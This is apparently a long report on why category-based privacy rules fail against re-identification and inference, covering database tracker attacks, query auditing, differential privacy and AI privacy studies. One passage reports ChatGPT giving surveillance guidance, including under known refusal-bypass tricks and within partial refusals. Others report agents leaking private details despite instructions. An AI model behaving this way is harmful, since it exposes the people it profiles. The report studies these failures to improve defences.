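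Two models never gave a correct name, so a test that checked only for names would score both as perfect, but they differed greatly in what else their answers revealed. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found the right name in 62% of cases and described the person in 99% of the answers that withheld it. GPT-5.6 Terra found the name in 18% of cases and nearly always returned an empty answer.

The instruction's second sentence, about not helping anyone else identify the person, should have ruled out such descriptions, but models followed it much less reliably than the part about names. This is a bad sign for cases where the model is the source, because the harm there comes entirely from descriptions. For example, the debt charity's volunteer could find the client without the model naming her.

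Harmless details can also reveal sensitive facts about a known person. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that remember a user's private details and answer routine messages for them. Suppose the user has diabetes and a travel coordinator asks about a hotel booking. An assistant might request a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast without mentioning the illness, but the coordinator could easily work it out.

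When the researchers told the assistants to protect privacy, three of the five stated the sensitive fact in fewer than 1% of cases. But a second model that read only the replies could still infer the fact in 16 to 25% of cases. The researchers corrected these figures for lucky guesses by subtracting how often the second model named the same fact when it was not in the assistant's memory. The figures still overstate the rate for a single message, because the researchers counted a leak if any of five replies gave the fact away within three guesses. This is attribute inference rather than re-identification, because the coordinator already knows who the user is, but it shows the same gap between avoiding a forbidden word and withholding the information.

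Agents can also gather private information that has little to do with identifying anyone. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) followed agents through everyday tasks and found that 79.2% of the private items in its test reached the agent at some point. Privacy checks lowered this only to between 74 and 78%. Without these checks, the agents disclosed at least one item in 46.8% of tasks. That figure counts tasks rather than items, so it can't be subtracted from the 79.2%. Still, a filter on the agent's final action would miss most of what the agent had read.

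### Asking ChatGPT for help with surveillance

In the experiments so far, a model was asked to find someone. A user can instead ask a model how to find people, then do the work with other tools. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested how ChatGPT handled such requests between March and May 2026, using the free public website without logging in. The requests covered topics such as camera networks, profiling individuals, unmasking anonymous accounts and inferring private traits from public data.

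ChatGPT gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of 55 plainly worded requests, or 60%. The researchers wrote the requests for the study, and Hussain did not try to assemble a representative sample, so the percentage does not show how often ChatGPT would answer surveillance requests in general. It also does not measure how often ChatGPT identified someone. One person judged whether each answer was substantive. Two AI models checked the judgements and agreed with at least 84% of them, so the count is probably about right for these requests.

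Some of the requests also had lawful uses, such as planning a city's cameras or checking whether delivery drivers are falling asleep. Refusing every request would have been a mistake, so the 40% that ChatGPT did not substantively answer cannot serve as a safety score either. The more worrying cases involved individuals. ChatGPT gave guidance on 12 of 17 requests about profiling, locating or unmasking people, and on 11 of 16 about inferring private traits. These counts include a second set of requests that used known tricks to get past refusals.

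A refusal rule based on a list of sensitive data types would hardly apply here. Someone who asks how to use a person's posts to work out where they live has not asked for a particular address, and a general explanation does not contain one. Only a rule about tracking people would apply. OpenAI's current usage policies contain such rules, but these took effect after this study.

ChatGPT complied most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, giving guidance on 11 of 12. Hussain infers that the model fails to detect how risks add up when capabilities are combined. This is plausible but not established, because there were so few requests and no matched set asking for each capability alone.

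Some of the refusals in this study still included useful help. When asked for a way to classify people's politics from their writing, ChatGPT described which features of language to measure and what kind of model to train, then said it could not supply a working script. In three other responses, it declined the request but included working code for a narrower version. Automated graders scored these three as harmless, and anyone who measured safety by counting refusals would have done the same.

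## Why judging each answer alone fails across many answers

A model can follow its privacy rule in every answer and still tell a volunteer enough to find a client. Researchers encountered the same problem in the 1970s with databases that gave out only totals and averages. Those databases checked how many people each answer covered, which hardly any category-based rule does, yet users could still work out single records by combining answers. This supports premise 4, that details are often joined outside what the rule checks, in cases where the model supplies the details. Researchers have since found a reliable way to limit such leaks from statistics, but it is hard to apply to conversation.

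### Subtracting one total from another

A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as how much a university pays its female staff in total, while keeping each person's record secret. The obvious safeguard is to refuse questions about very small groups. The system must also refuse questions about nearly everyone, because a user could subtract the answer from the total for the whole database to get the figure for the few people left out. If the database has n records and the smallest allowed group is k people, the system answers only questions that cover at least k and at most n − k people.

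Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed in 1979 how easily users can get round this rule. Their example is a college with 12 employees and a limit of 2. A user knows that an employee called Dodd is a woman and a professor of computer science, and wants to know her salary:

| Question | People who fit | Total salary | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female computer science professors | 1 | $15,000 | Refused |
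| All women | 5 | $90,000 | Answered |
| Women who are not computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 | Answered |

The user subtracts $75,000 from $90,000 and gets Dodd's salary. Subtracting the head counts, 5 − 4, confirms that nobody else fits her description.

Denning and colleagues call the group of four women a tracker. It works only for Dodd, but they also describe a general tracker, which works for anyone. This can be any group with at least 2k and at most n − 2k members, such as the college's seven men. The user first asks for the men's total and the women's total, which add up to $194,000. Then the user asks for the total for everyone who is a man or fits Dodd's description ($119,000), and for everyone who is a woman or fits it ($90,000). Dodd is in both groups and everyone else is in just one, so her salary is

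119,000 + 90,000 − 194,000 = 15,000

A stricter limit doesn't help much. General trackers can exist until k exceeds a quarter of the records, and a related method that uses two trackers works up to a third. With k at a third, the college's system would answer only questions about groups of four to eight people, which would make it much less useful. Trackers are also easy to find. In one medical database, ten characteristics or fewer singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients, and a user who knew ten such facts about a patient could have found a tracker within 1,024 questions.

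Sometimes the user doesn't even have to choose the groups. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a company that announces an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 employees, then hires Rick and announces a new average of $505,000. Neither average reveals anyone's pay by itself, but anyone who has seen both can work out that Rick earns

26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000

The size limit improves on a list of sensitive data types in one way, because it takes account of how few people fit, as premise 2 requires. But it fails because the system judges each question separately. *Secure Databases* (1979) similarly criticises the access controls of the time for having "no notion of a history of information already given out". A model that releases details one at a time can have the same weakness. Suppose the debt charity's model may mention any detail that at least 20 people in the town share. It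 can then reveal that the client is a nurse (about 800 people) and plays the oboe (about 20). Together, the two details probably fit only the client.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

One improvement is to check each new question against the answers already given, and refuse if together they would reveal someone's record. Computer scientists call this query auditing. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) addresses a flaw in this method: a refusal can itself reveal the secret.

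Suppose a user has learned from a database that the highest salary among Ann, Bob and Cat is $60,000. The user then asks for the highest salary among Ann and Bob. If the true answer is $60,000, the system can safely give it, because the user still won't know which of the two earns that much. If the true answer is lower, Cat must be the one who earns $60,000, so the system refuses. But it refuses only in that case, so the user can work out Cat's salary from the refusal.

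*Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example in which one refusal reveals three numbers. The user learns that three values add up to 15, asks for the highest, and gets a refusal. The highest must be at least 5. Any answer above 5 would fit several sets of values, so the system would have given it. All three values must therefore be 5.

The system can avoid this problem by deciding whether to refuse without looking at the true answer. It uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the user has already seen. It refuses if any answer that is still possible would reveal someone's value. After giving the highest of the three salaries, it would always refuse to give the highest of the first two. The user could have predicted this refusal and so learns nothing from it. However, the system also withholds many answers that would have been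 harmless.

An AI model can easily make the same mistake. Suppose a volunteer asks whether a client has any health problems. If the charity's model answers "none" for healthy clients and refuses only when the file mentions an illness, the volunteer can infer from any refusal that the client is ill. The model has to refuse this question for healthy clients too. An output filter that replaces a diagnosis with "[removed]" also reveals that there was a diagnosis.

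If a simple list makes a model refuse every question about a client's health, whatever the file contains, a refusal reveals nothing about the client. A rule that withholds only identifying details is more likely to leak information. Suppose the model will name a client's hobby unless few people in town share it, and 5% of clients have such a rare hobby. The volunteer can then infer from a refusal that the client is in that 5%, which provides log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information. The model could avoid this by withholding every client's hobbies, but then it would be following a category-based rule again.

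### Rebuilding a table from slightly wrong answers

Simply adding a small random error to each answer doesn't reliably hide the exact value. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork explains that if the error is new each time, a user can repeat the question and average the responses. Averaging a hundred responses cuts the typical error to a tenth. Giving the same response to every repeat doesn't solve the problem, because the user can ask the same thing in different words.

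In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors in the answers can fail to protect privacy even if nobody repeats a question. In the simplest version, which Dwork retells, each of n people has one secret yes-or-no value, such as whether they have HIV. A user can ask how many people in any chosen group have a "yes", and each answer is off by at most E.

1. The user asks about every possible group.
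2. The user goes through every possible table of secrets and discards any that disagrees with a response by more than E.
3. The user keeps any table that is left. There is always at least one, because the true table never disagrees by more than E.

The table the user keeps is wrong about at most 4E people. For the group whose true answer is "no", the database's response was at most E. The count from the user's table is within E of that response, so the table wrongly marks at most 2E people in the group as "yes". By the same reasoning, the table makes at most 2E mistakes among the people whose true answer is "yes".

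If the charity has 500 clients and each answer is off by at most one person, the user would get at least 496 secrets right. Nobody could ask about all 2^500 groups, but Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that needs far fewer questions. If the errors are much smaller than √n, about n(log n)² questions about random groups are enough, ignoring constant factors. This limit is serious because √n is roughly the error that comes from random sampling. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, or one percentage point, and most statisticians would want the added error to be smaller than that.

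The answers can also come from different organisations. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, tested what happens when two publishers release separate k-anonymous tables with some people in common, as in the example of Marcia's credit score. From each of two census datasets, they drew two samples that shared 5,000 people and made each sample k-anonymous separately, with k = 5 and occupation as the secret. An attacker who knew someone's other details could find that person's group in each table and keep only the occupations that appeared in both groups.

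This left only one possible occupation for about 12% of the people who appeared in both tables in the first dataset, and about 60% in the second. It left four or fewer for more than 60% in the first and about 95% in the second. Much of the difference is probably because the first dataset had only 14 possible occupations and the second had 247, which made two groups less likely to share an occupation by chance. Larger groups gave better protection. The test assumed that the attacker could always find the right group, but for one way of forming groups, a simple method did so only about 70% of the time. Still, both publishers would have fully followed their own rule, and possibly neither knew that the other's table existed.

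### A budget for answers

Differential privacy, which Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much any one person's record can affect what a database says. Let M be the procedure that produces the responses, including its random errors. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two tables D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible responses,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

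In differential privacy, the number ε (epsilon) limits how much including a person's record can change the probability of any response. If ε is 0.1, including the record can make a response at most about 11% more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.11. People can still learn general facts that also apply to that person, and Dwork shows that no useful database could prevent this.

A database owner does this by adding the right amount of random error. The amount depends on how far one person can change the true answer, as the title *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* suggests (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017, the journal version of the 2006 paper). One person can change a count by at most 1, so a random error averaging 1/ε is enough. For ε = 0.1 that is an error of about 10, which is tolerable in a count of several hundred clients but makes a count of one client useless.

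The definition also limits the total privacy loss across many answers. If a user gets k answers (k now being the number of answers), each with its own random error and a privacy loss of ε, the total loss is at most kε, because the probability of a whole series of responses is the product of the separate probabilities. One person's record can change each of these by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can change the product by a factor of at most e^(kε). Ten answers at 0.1 each give a total of 1, which allows a factor of 2.7. Fifty give a total of 5, which allows a factor of 148, a weak guarantee.

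The owner can therefore set a total budget and stop answering when users have used it up. Trackers no longer work, because each total contains an error large enough to hide one person's salary. The guarantee holds whatever else the user knows, and Ganta and colleagues prove that it still does under some weaker versions of the definition. The owner only has to keep a running total of ε and doesn't have to foresee how anyone will combine the answers.

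### Why conversation has no ready equivalent

A budget like this would be very useful for a chatbot, but it is hard to say how much of it one ordinary sentence uses. The definition compares the responses with and without one person's record. A total for 500 clients hardly changes when one record is removed, but when a volunteer asks about a particular client, the whole answer depends on that client's file. The model will almost certainly mention the oboe if it is in the file and almost certainly won't if it isn't, so the ratio between the two probabilities is too large for any small value of ε to bound.

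To lower the ratio, the model would sometimes have to say something false. A survey method from 1965, which Fioretto and colleagues describe, does this deliberately. Each respondent secretly flips a coin and tells the truth on tails. On heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A person whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" three-quarters of the time, and a person whose true answer is "no" does so a quarter of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Researchers can correct for the coins because they only want to know the share of people whose true answer is "yes". A volunteer helping one client can't correct a single answer this way, and would get a false one a quarter of the time.

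Making an answer vaguer doesn't solve this either. "Works in health care" fits more people than "nurse", but it still rules out bus drivers. It is also unclear what counts as one person's data. A row in a table usually describes one person, but a sentence in a case file may describe a client, her former husband and their son.

Developers can train a model with differential privacy, which limits how much the model learns from any one training record. This could help with facts that the model would otherwise repeat from memory. It doesn't protect information in a file that the model opens to answer a question.

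### Several agents with a piece each

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether AI agents could notice when harmless answers together reveal something private. In one example, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second can see purchases and the third can see insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition. The attacker concludes that John is worried about his heart, though no agent said so.

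The researchers wrote 119 scenarios of this kind, some with a harmful conclusion and some with a harmless one that a user might legitimately need. They gave the attacking model a correct plan for what to ask, so the leakage figures are close to the worst case.

They proposed two defences. In the "theory of mind" defence, each agent considers what the questioner may already know and be trying to work out, then decides whether to answer. In the collaborative defence, the agents share a record of all their questions and answers and vote on each new question, and a single vote against is enough to refuse it. In this table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of harmful cases in which the attacker failed completely, and the second is the percentage of harmless tasks that succeeded:

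| What each agent used | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Plus a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Plus that list and its own past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Several votes by one agent | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
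| Shared record and vote | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

The list in this experiment told the agents which combinations of facts to protect, so it was much more precise than a list of sensitive data types, but it still made little difference to blocking. Adding a record of past questions helped GPT-5 a lot but did little or nothing for the other two models, so a record seems to be useful only if the model can work out what it implies.

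Both proposed defences blocked most attacks. Theory of mind made the agents less useful, especially Gemini, while the shared record and vote did not. One agent voting several times, without seeing the others' records, also blocked most attacks. Much of the protection therefore probably comes from letting one vote veto an answer. The main benefit of pooling records was that Qwen and Gemini wrongly refused fewer harmless requests.

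The researchers paired each harmful case with a harmless one, and even the best performer, Gemini with the shared record, handled both correctly in only 61.8% of pairs. The defence also depends on all the agents belonging to one system. The orchestra that published the concert programme doesn't share a record with the debt charity, so when the charity's agents vote, they can't take account of what the orchestra has already revealed.

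### Testing a definition of compositional harm

If every answer is acceptable, it is hard to say who did anything wrong. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, a legal paper, propose a definition for such cases. A compositional privacy harm meets three conditions:

1. Each step is lawful by itself.
2. Each step is necessary, so that without it the information would not have reached the place where it did harm.
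3. The whole chain breaks the norms of the setting in which the person first shared the information, or a legal rule protecting it, and has a real effect on them.

Their example is a cancer survivor, X, whose country lets survivors keep a past diagnosis from insurers. X tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and the chatbot's memory feature stores this. Later X asks the chatbot to help with an insurance form. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital check-ups and a career break for health reasons. X submits the form, and the insurer's software rates X as a higher risk.

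The second condition seems to hold, because the hints came from the chatbot's memory and the insurer's software acted on them. The third also seems to hold, because something X said in search of support raised the price of insurance. The first is more doubtful. KC and colleagues acknowledge that the law protecting survivors might also forbid insurers to use indirect signs of cancer, which would make the insurer's step unlawful. They reply that the insurer would not know it had broken the law, and that only someone who reconstructed the whole chain could find out. That explains why the harm is hard to detect, but the step would still be unlawful. The definition would work better if it required only that each step look acceptable to someone who reviews that step in isolation.

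With that change, the definition also suits refusal rules, because the rule allows every answer about the oboist. But the second condition would still exclude some bad cases. Suppose the model also mentions that the client runs the town's chess club. The volunteer could now find the client through either the club or the orchestra, so neither detail is necessary and the harm no longer counts as compositional, even though the second way of finding the client leaves them worse off.

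### What a rule with memory would need

A rule could apply to the whole series of answers instead of to each one separately. If the charity's model had already told a volunteer the client's job and town, it would then withhold the detail about the oboe. Within one conversation this takes no extra record, because the earlier answers are already there. It is much harder across conversations, because the model would need a record of what it had said before.

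The model would have to link questions from the same person. The charity can make volunteers log in, but a member of the public can often open a second account with a chatbot, and two volunteers can share their answers. To guard against that, the model would have to count every detail it had given to anyone. But then, once one volunteer had learned the client's job and town, no other volunteer could learn about the oboe, even for a good reason.

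The safeguard would also have to link "the nurse with the gambling debt" and "the woman who rang on Tuesday" as the same client, which is what it is meant to prevent others from doing. It couldn't just add up the bits of identifying information in each detail, because details overlap, so its record would have to include the details themselves.

Dwork says that checking every question against the full history is computationally infeasible, even for ordinary databases. If users can phrase questions freely enough, no program can always tell whether two questions are equivalent. A model could still make a rough judgement, and GPT-5's 92.1% in the multi-agent test suggests that some models can do this fairly well when the history is short and tidy.

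Memory also creates a privacy problem for the people who ask. If the model refuses to tell a volunteer about a client's hobbies because it has already told others too much, the volunteer learns that somebody has been asking about that client. *The Privacy of the Analyst and the Power of the State* (Dwork, Naor and Vadhan, 2012) studies this trade-off for differentially private statistics. It proves that a system whose answers don't depend on other people's questions can answer only about n² counting questions with useful accuracy, where n is the number of people in the data. Systems that keep a record of past questions can answer far more, but their answers may reveal what other people asked. The paper also presents a system that protects both the people in the data and the people asking, but its errors are larger. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the error for 10,000 people rises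 from about 1% to about 10%.

The record would itself be a tempting target, because it would show which volunteer asked about which client and hold in one place every detail the model had released about each client. Jarin and colleagues showed that stored memories can leak by getting Gemini to email out most of what it had stored about their invented users. Under the GDPR, the charity would also need a lawful reason to keep the record and could not keep it for longer than necessary. Deleting it after a month would reduce the risk, but a patient volunteer could then start again, and the oboe would still help identify the client as much as before.

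For a charity with a few dozen volunteers, the benefits may well outweigh these drawbacks, since it has good reason to log access to its files anyway. A public chatbot would need a lasting record of what it had told each user about every private person they mentioned, and that record could easily do more harm than the answers it was meant to prevent.

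## Protection that judges what can be inferred

The most direct way to protect an unnamed person is to check what a recipient could infer about them from any type of information. Researchers and lawyers have proposed testing a text before publication with a model that tries to identify the people in it, judging whether each disclosure suits its setting, and making companies justify the inferences they draw. The first approach has the best results against re-identification. In one set of interviews, it left at most 13% of the speakers identifiable, compared with 49 to 75% after entity masking. But it is slow, protects only against attackers like the one it simulates, and is hard to use in a chatbot that has to answer at once.

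### Attacking a text before publishing it

The team that had shown models guessing Reddit users' traits went on to use the same ability as a defence. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) make two models take turns:

1. An attacking model reads the text and guesses eight traits of the writer, such as age, occupation and location.
2. A rewriting model sees those guesses and removes or blurs the passages that gave the traits away.
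3. The attacking model tries again on the new version.
4. The loop stops when the attacker can no longer infer any of the traits, or after a set number of rounds.

In one example, a Reddit user mentions walking over to see the "left shark thing" live after final exams. The left shark was a dancer in the half-time show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona. A masking tool finds no place name to remove, but an attacking model can infer the city from the mention of the shark. The rewriting model then uses that inference to remove the mention.

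The researchers tested the loop on the comments of 426 real Reddit users. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the traits correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after a commercial masking tool from Microsoft had edited them. After three rounds of the loop it guessed 45.3%, and after five rounds 41.6%. When GPT-4 rewrote the text without seeing an attacker's guesses, five rounds protected the writers less than two rounds of the full loop. Fifty participants also rated whether they would use the edited texts in an online conversation, and the loop's versions scored 0.93 out of 1, against 0.37 for the masked ones.

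Much of what remained was vague, so the 41.6% figure is less bad than it sounds. After three rounds, the attacker still got the writer's country right 46.1% of the time but the city only 1.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% for the city after masking. The city matters far more for re-identification because a country has millions of people. Some of the remaining guesses were only stereotypes. The loop removed every mention of one writer's sex from a comment about lipstick, and the attacker still guessed correctly that the writer was a woman. It is hard to say whether that should count as a leak.

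One practical drawback of the loop is that it sends the private text to whichever company runs the model. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained a small model that does the whole job on the user's own computer. On synthetic comments, it cut an outside attacker's accuracy from 62.0% to 19.5%, while the best version of the loop with a commercial model cut it to 36.5%. However, the small model lost much more of the original meaning. A judge scored how well it preserved meaning at 0.42 out of 1 at its most private setting, against about 0.75 for the commercial model.

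When they penalised the small model during training only for the attacker's correct guesses, it learned to disguise clues instead of deleting them, a bit like replacing "hook turn" with "that turn where you go left to go right". The attacker used in training guessed wrong, but a stronger one recovered the facts. Penalising every confident guess, right or wrong, mostly fixed this.

If an attacker's guess has no basis in the text, the rewriting model may damage a harmless passage in response. *GuardianAgent* (2026) therefore ignores any guess that neither appears in the original text nor shares a significant word with it. This looks like a mistake, because the guess "Melbourne" shares no word with a comment about a hook turn, and the check would discard the kind of inference that masking already misses. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026)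 takes a more promising approach by passing the attacker's step-by-step reasoning to the rewriting model, so that the edits can break a particular step. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that loops of this kind can ruin a text when small local models run them.

All of this protects against attribute inference. The eight traits are also a list, but of conclusions instead of words. They include occupation and location, so the loop would help the debt charity's client, but none of them would lead it to remove a scientist's unusual laboratory method.

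Li and colleagues designed AURA for this gap. A model with web search first reads the interview and extends the eight traits with anything else that might identify the speaker. A loop like the one above then finds the passages to change. Another step writes several sets of replacements for those passages only, and the software picks the most private version, breaking ties by choosing the one that loses the least content. The table shows how many of the 53 interviews three attackers could still match to a person or small group. The last column shows the share of research content that survived, measured by whether a judge could still connect facts about a speaker's background with what the speaker said.

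| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Content kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity masking with Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6 |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5 |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0 |
| Staab and colleagues' loop | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3 |
| AURA, eight traits only | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7 |
| AURA, traits chosen for each interview | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0 |
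| Strictest rewriting with differential privacy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

Both AURA rows used GPT-4.1, so the drop between them comes from looking for what identifies each speaker instead of working through a fixed list. This is some of the clearest evidence against lists, because little else changed. Looking for identifying details also removed about a quarter of the content that made the interviews worth publishing. The detailed instructions did worse than the short ones, probably because they also specified what to preserve.

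AURA's checklist of overly specific details was also written for this set of interviews, so AURA may do less well on other texts. The agent with web search runs only once, at the start, because running it in every round would cost too much. A weaker attacker without web access then checks the edits.

### Judging whether a disclosure suits its setting

In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on how information moves and only partly on what the information is about. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argues that each social setting has its own norms about what people may share and with whom. A patient can tell a doctor about an illness without expecting the doctor to tell the patient's employer. A later article, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five parameters: the subject, the sender,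 the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes).

Here are three flows of the same fact about the debt charity's client:

| Parameter | Asking for help | Concert programme | Idle question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The client | The client | The client |
| Sender | The client | The orchestra | The charity's model |
| Recipient | A debt adviser | The audience | A volunteer not working on the case |
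| Type of information | Plays the oboe | Plays the oboe | Plays the oboe |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to sort out debts | Public credit for a performer | On request, for no stated reason |

A category-based rule has to treat all three alike because the type of information is the same. Contextual integrity allows the first two but not the idle question. The model can reach this answer without counting oboists, so the theory is much easier to apply than premise 2 of the argument against lists. The theory also covers cases where the model itself does the investigating. For example, someone who blogs anonymously about nursing expects strangers to read the posts but presumably doesn't expect them to trace the writer.

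Contextual integrity is weaker when every flow of information is proper. A volunteer handling the client's case may need to know about evening rehearsals to arrange a phone call, and can then find the client as easily as a volunteer not involved in the case could. Searching for the concert programme would violate contextual integrity, but the search happens after the model has answered.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, tested a similar problem in agents with long-term memory. In one of their 288 invented cases, a conversation explains that a code name refers to a repayment plan for rent arrears at a neighbourhood centre. Other conversations link the user's next payment to that name and give the date. No single conversation reveals that the user is in arrears. The user later asks for a message to a letting office about moving a payment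 date, which does not require mentioning the plan. Across six memory systems, the agent stated the whole secret in 5.9 to 13.9% of cases, despite instructions not to volunteer private facts, and in 22.9% when it could see every conversation in full. A check that labelled each stored item separately would have passed every item. The answers came from a small model, so larger ones may behave differently.

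Researchers have also tried to make models apply the five parameters themselves. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, which makes a model list each information flow in a planned message, label it "allow" or "withhold" and give a reason. On a standard test, it cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3%. It worked less well in longer jobs, where the leak rate for OpenAI's o3 using three tools fell from 28.6% to 16.7%.

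Models can also be trained to limit what they reveal. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) used about 700 artificial examples to train models, rewarding them for finishing a task with only the information that suited it. According to Microsoft, this reduced leaks from 52.9% to 33.9% for the largest of four small models and barely changed its helpfulness. Leaks did not fall for another of the four, Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 18.2% to 18.5%.

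Newer models still make many of these mistakes. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models office tasks in which some of the material was necessary and some was unsuitable for the recipient. The models passed on at least one unsuitable item in 15.8 to 50.9% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1, which leaked least, conveyed only 53% of what the recipient needed, while Grok-3, which leaked most, conveyed 95%. Larger models and longer reasoning did not solve the problem.

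Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, tested more recent models on workplace decisions such as assigning tickets and discharging patients. A single agent with access to everything included 19.3% of the inappropriate details in its working summary with GPT-6 Astra, 40.3% with Claude Fable 5.1 and 49.5% with Kimi K2.5. These figures count a detail if it appeared in any of three runs, so one run would leak less. The breakdown for GPT-5.6 Sol is more useful than the totals:

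- personal details with no bearing on the task: 0.2%;
- private details attached to a fact the task needed, such as the medical reason for an absence: 35.7%;
- details that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision: 42.9%.

The model was very good at leaving out gossip but poor at leaving out details that seemed useful. This leaves the oboist poorly protected, because a model will usually mention an instrument when it seems to help answer the question.

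Two filters that checked the agent's summary cut the inappropriate share to about 6%, but the summary then contained only 75 to 78% of the necessary facts, down from 97%. A small model trained for contextual integrity did far worse than the general models, at 76.2%, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its size.

Consistency is also a problem. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, reprints the summary of a test called CIMemories, in which GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from one to 40, and to 25.1% when it got the same prompts five times, leaking different details each time. A volunteer who asks again may therefore get what the model withheld before. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) objects that training still leaves the decision to the model, and proposes enforcing the rules about information flows in the surrounding software instead.

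People do not always agree about the norms either. In invented office scenarios, human reviewers agreed with Gupta and colleagues' labels for appropriate information 86.5% of the time, so a model can't be expected to score perfectly. The norms for a new kind of service may not exist yet.

### A right to reasonable inferences

A technical check can limit what a model reveals, but the recipient may still draw conclusions and act on them. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed in 2019 that the law should control this step. They argued that European data protection law covers the data that go into an inference better than the inference itself. Their right would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain:

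1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person concerned could then challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

This right would work well against the program that guessed sexual orientation from Facebook likes. In the earlier example, only about 17% of the men the program flagged were gay, so a company would struggle to call it reliable. The program would also fail the other tests for almost any purpose. The right avoids the difficulty that Solove saw in the special categories, because nobody has to decide whether a like is sensitive data.

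It fits re-identification less well, because a successful re-identification does harm by being accurate. The reliability test would catch some of the false statements in the dossiers on volunteers, but it would not protect a client whom someone had correctly named. Only the first two tests could help, and they depend on what a regulator finds acceptable, which is about as uncertain as the norms in contextual integrity.

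Critics doubt that an individual right is a suitable tool. The law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman argued in 2022 that companies can draw inferences about one person from data about many others, so giving people control over their own data leaves much of the problem unsolved. People also rarely know when someone has drawn an inference about them, so they usually can't challenge it.

*AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026), a student essay on American proposals, adds that a model can produce an inference on demand without anyone storing it, which leaves no record to correct or delete. Ogbogu proposes that companies audit what their models can infer and publish the results. The point about records is good, but regulators might not learn much from the audits. Any capable model can work out a city from a remark about traffic, so nearly all models would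 fail. Auditing what a particular product does with that ability would be more informative.

The right would also be aimed at organisations. A volunteer who looks up an oboist out of curiosity makes no formal decision that a regulator could review.

### What no check can promise

In 2006 Dwork proved that no useful release of data can rule out every harm that comes from combining it with outside knowledge. Her example is about height. Suppose that people's exact heights are secret, and that a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. Someone knows only that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That says little until they look up the average, and then they have her exact height:

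height = published average − 2 inches

Gross does not have to be in the database, so removing her record would not help.

The general proof builds on the same trick. Readers of a useful release must learn something they could not have guessed. Whatever they learn, someone could already have information that reveals a secret only when combined with that new fact, like the remark about Lithuanian women. The publisher can prevent every such case only by removing everything readers could have learned.

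This rules out the strongest claim for inference-based protection, that nobody could work out anything harmful from a text. It matters less in practice, because few secrets are expressed relative to an average, as in the Lithuanian example, and the theorem doesn't establish how often real outsiders have the knowledge they would need. Dwork's response was differential privacy, which guarantees only that one person's record adds little risk.

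Text has no such guarantee, but a publisher can make the weaker claim that certain attackers, with certain tools, failed on a certain date. HIPAA's Expert Determination already requires roughly this. The date matters because attackers improve. Staab and colleagues say their method gives no guarantee against a stronger model or one with more background knowledge. Li and colleagues advise publishers to test against several attackers and tell participants about the remaining risk.

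### The checker has to be an investigator

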